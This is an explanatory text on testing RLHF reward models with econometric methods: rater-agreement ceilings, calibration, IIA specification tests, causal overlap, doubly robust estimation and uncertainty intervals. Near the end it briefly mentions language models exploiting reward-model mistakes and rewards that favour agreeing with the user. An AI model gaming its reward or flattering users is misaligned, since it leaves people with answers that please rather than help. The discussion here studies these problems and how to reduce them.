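Many of the experiments on near-duplicates used simulated raters, whose choices follow a rule the researchers wrote. Only real people's choices can show whether the logit describes human raters. Econometricians check a choice model by asking how well it predicts new choices, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, whether its restrictions hold, whether the way the data were collected distorts the estimates, and how much the estimates would change with a different sample. Research on reward models usually reports how well the model predicts new choices, but reports the other checks much less often.

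### How accurate could a reward model be?

Accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, a model that ranks it first will match a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time, which is the best any model can do without information about the rater.

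In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, more often on law and less often on the arts. The paper treats this agreement rate as a practical upper bound on accuracy and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to that bound.

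The true ceiling may be higher than the agreement rate. Two raters who each side with the majority 80% of the time agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either may depart from it. Agreement of 71.4% implies a ceiling of 71% if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, but 83% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Narrowing this range requires more than three labels per pair.

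Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67% on which was safer, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. When *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

People also disagree with themselves when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". If each person has fixed utilities and fresh noise on each occasion, someone who picks the answer with higher utility 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time. The sample is small,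 but the result suggests that differences in taste don't explain all the disagreement between raters.

*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with human votes from a chatbot arena, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% | 88% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 66% | 72% |
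| Generic | 376 | 60% | 74% |

Reward models score much higher on some benchmarks. One model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reached 91% on RewardBench, a standard collection of good and bad answers. People rarely dispute RewardBench's labels, so this score doesn't mean the model has beaten the ceiling. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports 98% agreement between the labels and doctoral students' verdicts on 50 items that the best reward models often got wrong. A high score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict choices between answers of similar quality.

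Accuracy doesn't reflect how confident a prediction was, so researchers can compare choice models by their average loss instead. Knox and colleagues did this and found that a model based on regret fitted people's choices better than one based on summed reward.

### Do answers predicted to win 80% of the time win 80%?

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of winning, that answer should win about 80% of the time. We can check this with a single label per pair by grouping pairs that have similar predictions.

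Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran this check on early reward models at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers as a function of the difference in score. For a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the results lay close to the logistic curve. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmfulness judgements was slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the model predicted.

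Raters in this project rated how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers dropped the weakest preferences, so the test left out many close calls. The result also applies only to answers like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found significant failures when RLHF raised scores much higher.

Good calibration doesn't establish that the fitted utility gaps are right, because a logit and a probit can match the same choice frequencies with different gaps. Errors can also cancel within a group of pairs. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that raters will prefer the first response in every pair. If 60% of raters prefer it in half the pairs and all of them prefer it in the other half, the average is still 80%, so the model passes the calibration test despite being wrong about every pair.

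Newer papers usually report the *expected calibration error*, which is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. If 100 answers are predicted to win 60% of the time but win 65%, and 300 are predicted to win 80% of the time but win 72%, the error is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.25 percentage points.

Reported errors vary widely. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, three models have errors of 26.7, 10.6 and 5.2 points on RewardBench, and the most accurate model has the smallest error. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, reports an error below 3 points on another benchmark, after using half the test data to fit a multiplier and a constant for the score differences. The multiplier plays the same role as β, so part of the low error comes from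 estimating the amount of noise after training.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined reward models that had to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact requirements, perhaps because a small slip there can make an answer completely wrong.

All these newer tests measure calibration against a benchmark's correct answers. A prediction of 80% therefore means an 80% chance that an answer is correct, rather than that 80% of people would prefer it. A reward model that gave every correct answer a probability of 100% would be perfectly calibrated on such a benchmark, but badly overconfident when predicting the choices of raters who split 60/40.

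Two projects come closer to testing predictions against people's votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses 900 arena prompts to compare two versions of Google's Gemma, and finds that AI judges predict the human win rate better after special training. *CHARM* (2025) finds that reward models overvalue some chatbots relative to their arena ratings, and corrects for this. But both compare win rates averaged over many prompts, so errors on individual pairs can cancel. No published test appears to repeat Bai and colleagues' check on a current reward model with new human votes.

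### Removing an option

Calibration tests a model's predicted probabilities, while a specification test checks whether the model's restrictions hold. McFadden and Hausman (1984) presented the best-known specification test for the logit in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. They observed that most analysts knew what Luce's IIA implied, but that it had "remained basically a maintained assumption in applications".

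The test, usually called the *Hausman–McFadden test*, has three steps:

1. Fit the logit to choices from the full set of options.
2. Remove one option, drop everyone who chose it, and fit the logit again.
3. Compare the two sets of weights.

If Luce's IIA holds, removing an option doesn't change the odds among the others, so the two sets of weights should differ only by chance.

Suppose a red bus and a blue bus differ by two minutes in travel time and share nearly all their noise. Almost everyone who takes a bus takes the faster one, which makes travel time look very important. But few drivers would switch to a bus if it were two minutes faster. A logit fitted to the car and both buses gives time a weight somewhere between those implied by these two patterns. Refitting it without the blue bus leaves only the choice between the car and the red bus, so the estimated weight on time falls.

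We can test whether such a change is too large to be chance by dividing the squared difference between the two estimates by the difference between their variances. For example, if the weight is 0.80 with the full set and 0.50 without the blue bus, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15, the statistic is 0.30² / (0.15² − 0.10²) = 7.2. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so we reject the logit. The same calculation works for several weights, using matrices.

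A test of Luce's IIA needs at least three options, because removing one from a pair leaves nothing to choose between. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't reveal a failure of IIA, as Xu and colleagues show with their example of pets. Pairwise comparisons can still cast doubt on a single reward, for example by forming a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The test also needs measured features that vary. Suppose raters choose each of two detailed answers 30% of the time and a brief one 40%. Removing one detailed answer and the raters who chose it leaves the odds between the other two at 30 to 40, so a model with a separate score for each answer passes. An experiment can test Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) more directly by showing some raters all three answers and others only two. IIA fails if the detailed answer beats the brief one 60 to 40 among raters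 who saw only those two.

Another option is to fit a more general model and test whether it reduces to the logit. A mixed logit does so when the variance of people's weights is zero, and *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program Stata, recommends testing this. The mixed logit has its own restrictions, and Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2020) generalised the original test to check them in *Specification test on mixed logit models*.

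There seems to be no published Hausman–McFadden test on raters' choices between model answers. The nearest work examines choices made by AI systems. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines an index of how much a language model's odds change when it is given more options, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes a pre-registered test of a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options. According to the second paper, adding a near-duplicate, a similar option or a clearly inferior decoy also changes the odds in human choices, so raters probably violate Luce's IIA at least sometimes.

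Suitable data already exist, such as the choices among four answers that Ziegler and colleagues collected and the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected. With rankings, researchers could fit one reward to the answers ranked first and another to the answers ranked second, treating each second-ranked answer as a choice from those left after the first was removed. If the logit model holds, the two rewards should agree apart from sampling error.

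### Which pairs do raters see?

Even a correct choice model can give misleading results if the pairs in the data are unusual. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and nearly all the accurate answers in the data are long. A reward model that rewards length will predict their choices almost as well as one that rewards accuracy. Training against the model that rewards length may then produce long answers that are no more accurate.

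Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. The prompt and the two answers are like a medical treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. We see how each rater responds to the pair they were shown, but want to know how they would have responded to other pairs. The data can answer this under three conditions:

- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that pair.
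- *No confounding*: nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs a rater sees and which answers they prefer.
- *Overlap*: every relevant combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset could include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the third condition with overlap in features. The data must contain every combination of the features that matter, such as long inaccurate answers and short accurate ones, and the reward model must be able to recognise those features.

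They tested the effect of weak overlap on answers from UltraFeedback that already had scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. A formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness supplied the choices. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the reward models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative:

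| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. An ordinary test on held-out data would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy in the middle column barely falls.

Confounding arises when people judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model could then learn that technical questions should get technical answers, when the preference actually comes from the experts who asked them.

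Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with the dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, in which the raters who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests and those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The reward models took each rater's goal as an input, though developers rarely know it in practice. When each goal always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all the models scored just under 55% on the opposite combinations, barely better than guessing. Mixing goals and prompts in the training data helped, as did training a network to ignore clues about the type of prompt.

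Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent this kind of confounding, but it would not solve the overlap problem. That requires answers designed to separate qualities such as length and accuracy. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also describes a proposal to use *instrumental variables*, which are factors that change which answers a rater sees but don't otherwise affect the choice. One example is random assignment of raters to different language models.

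### Two chances to be right

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of using choices between a starting model's answers to evaluate a different model. They measure how often that model's answers would be preferred to the starting model's.

Suppose the starting model writes polite and curt emails equally often, and raters choose the polite one in 70% of mixed pairs. A new model that always writes polite emails would beat the starting model 60% of the time, counting half a win when both are polite. There are two simple ways to estimate this figure:

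- Ask a preference model, such as a fitted logit. If it wrongly predicts that raters are indifferent, the estimate is 50%.
- Reweight the recorded choices by how much more often the new model writes each answer than the starting model did. This fails if we have the starting model's probabilities wrong, which can easily happen with public datasets.

The *doubly robust* method starts with the first estimate and corrects it using the differences between actual and predicted choices, weighted as in the second estimate. In mixed pairs, the polite email wins 20 percentage points more often than the faulty preference model predicts. Mixed pairs make up half the data, so with the correct weights the correction raises the estimate by 10 points to 60%.

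If the preference model is right and the weights are wrong, the actual and predicted choices match on average, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 60%. The method fails only if both are wrong. If we also believed that the starting model wrote polite emails 80% of the time, the estimate would be 56%.

The proof requires that the starting model sampled both answers independently and had a reasonable chance of writing anything the new model writes. The method doesn't correct for unrepresentative raters, or for raters who favour length over accuracy. It also optimizes for a high win rate, so it has the drawbacks of using win rates in place of average utility.

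In a simulation with film reviews, the estimates had large errors only when both components were wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues then used the method to train language models. On summaries of Reddit posts, its output beat that of seven variants of DPO between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model did about as well as DPO. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so they don't establish that people would prefer the results.

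### Choices without consequences

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report in surveys, from *revealed preferences*, which they show by how they spend money or time. A rater's choice resembles a survey answer. For example, a rater who compares two tax explanations earns the same fee whichever one they pick and will not have to file a return based on it.

Surveys are known to produce *hypothetical bias*, a difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites analyses of earlier studies in which this bias changed estimates of what people would pay by factors of 1.2 to 3.13. Those studies mostly asked directly about money. The paper also reviews nearly 60 studies in which people chose between described options, as raters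 do. Among these, bias was often negligible in health studies and common in transport and consumer goods studies, while the evidence was mixed in environmental studies.

Many of these studies found that people overstated how much they would pay in total or how often they would buy, but that their stated trade-offs between features matched those in their real choices. This is encouraging for reward models, because raters have to choose an answer and so reveal only how they compare the two. The trade-offs often matched only after researchers allowed for different amounts of noise in stated and real choices. Raters' choices might therefore show the right balance between courtesy and brevity even if the β estimated from them is wrong for real use.

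Stated choices may be less reliable on moral questions. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy appearing generous when it costs them nothing. Raters might similarly favour cautious or high-minded answers that they would find unhelpful in their own lives. In other experiments, people answered truthfully if they thought their choices had a real chance of influencing policy, so it may help to tell raters how developers will use their choices.

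Arena votes are closer to real use, since people ask their own questions, but voters give up nothing by choosing an answer. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares language models' predictions of which qualities attract engagement with the engagement that answers received on online platforms. The models' preferences did not reliably match actual engagement, and may have given too much weight to explicitly logical presentation. But the judges were language models, and engagement is an imperfect measure of value.

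No published study appears to compare paid raters' choices with what users later do with the same answers. Researchers could run one by having raters compare two drafts, giving each draft to a random half of the users who asked for one, and recording how often users send each draft.

### How uncertain is a reward?

Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer the polite email. The estimated utility gap is 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. If the starting model writes the polite email 20% of the time and the KL weight τ is 0.5, the best model would write it 43% of the time at the lower end of that interval and 82% at the upper end. Training on only the 0.99 estimate ignores this uncertainty.

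Intervals are fairly easy to calculate when there are only a few language models to rank. *DSArena* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 2,038 votes on how well 12 language models perform data science tasks. It calculates intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the votes, with repeats, and refitting the Bradley–Terry model to each sample.

A reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, but its training data often contains only one vote per pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that treating the logit as a regression on differences between the answers' features gives confidence intervals for differences in reward. The standard formulas for these intervals become unreliable if earlier results influenced which pairs the developers collected, if raters differ, or if the choice model is wrong.

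Machine-learning researchers more often train several reward models and measure how much their scores vary. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares this approach with others, including a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty in the final layer of a single network. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, each plus or minus 0.3, the gap could be between 0.4 and 1.6, so the probability that the first answer is preferred could range from 60% to 83%.

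Preference data don't identify the zero point of the reward scale, so two reward models can predict identical choices even if one scores every response 5 points higher. That offset makes the rewards look uncertain, so *RewardUQ* describes a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

No method in that comparison was always best. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, and several methods did much better when they started from a network already trained as a reward model. The probability bounds had calibration errors below 1 percentage point, but these were also measured against benchmark labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also points out that a good average doesn't rule out failures on some kinds of question. For example, intervals that contain the true reward 90% of the time overall might nearly always miss it for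 legal questions.

Developers can use the intervals to choose which pairs to label next. They can also subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards so that the language model doesn't exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), such a penalty significantly reduced this exploitation and improved the final language model. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better intervals lead to better training. An interval covers only the kinds of error its method allows for. If all the raters favour agreement with the user, several reward models trained on their choices may give the agreeing answer nearly the same high score, and the penalty will be small.
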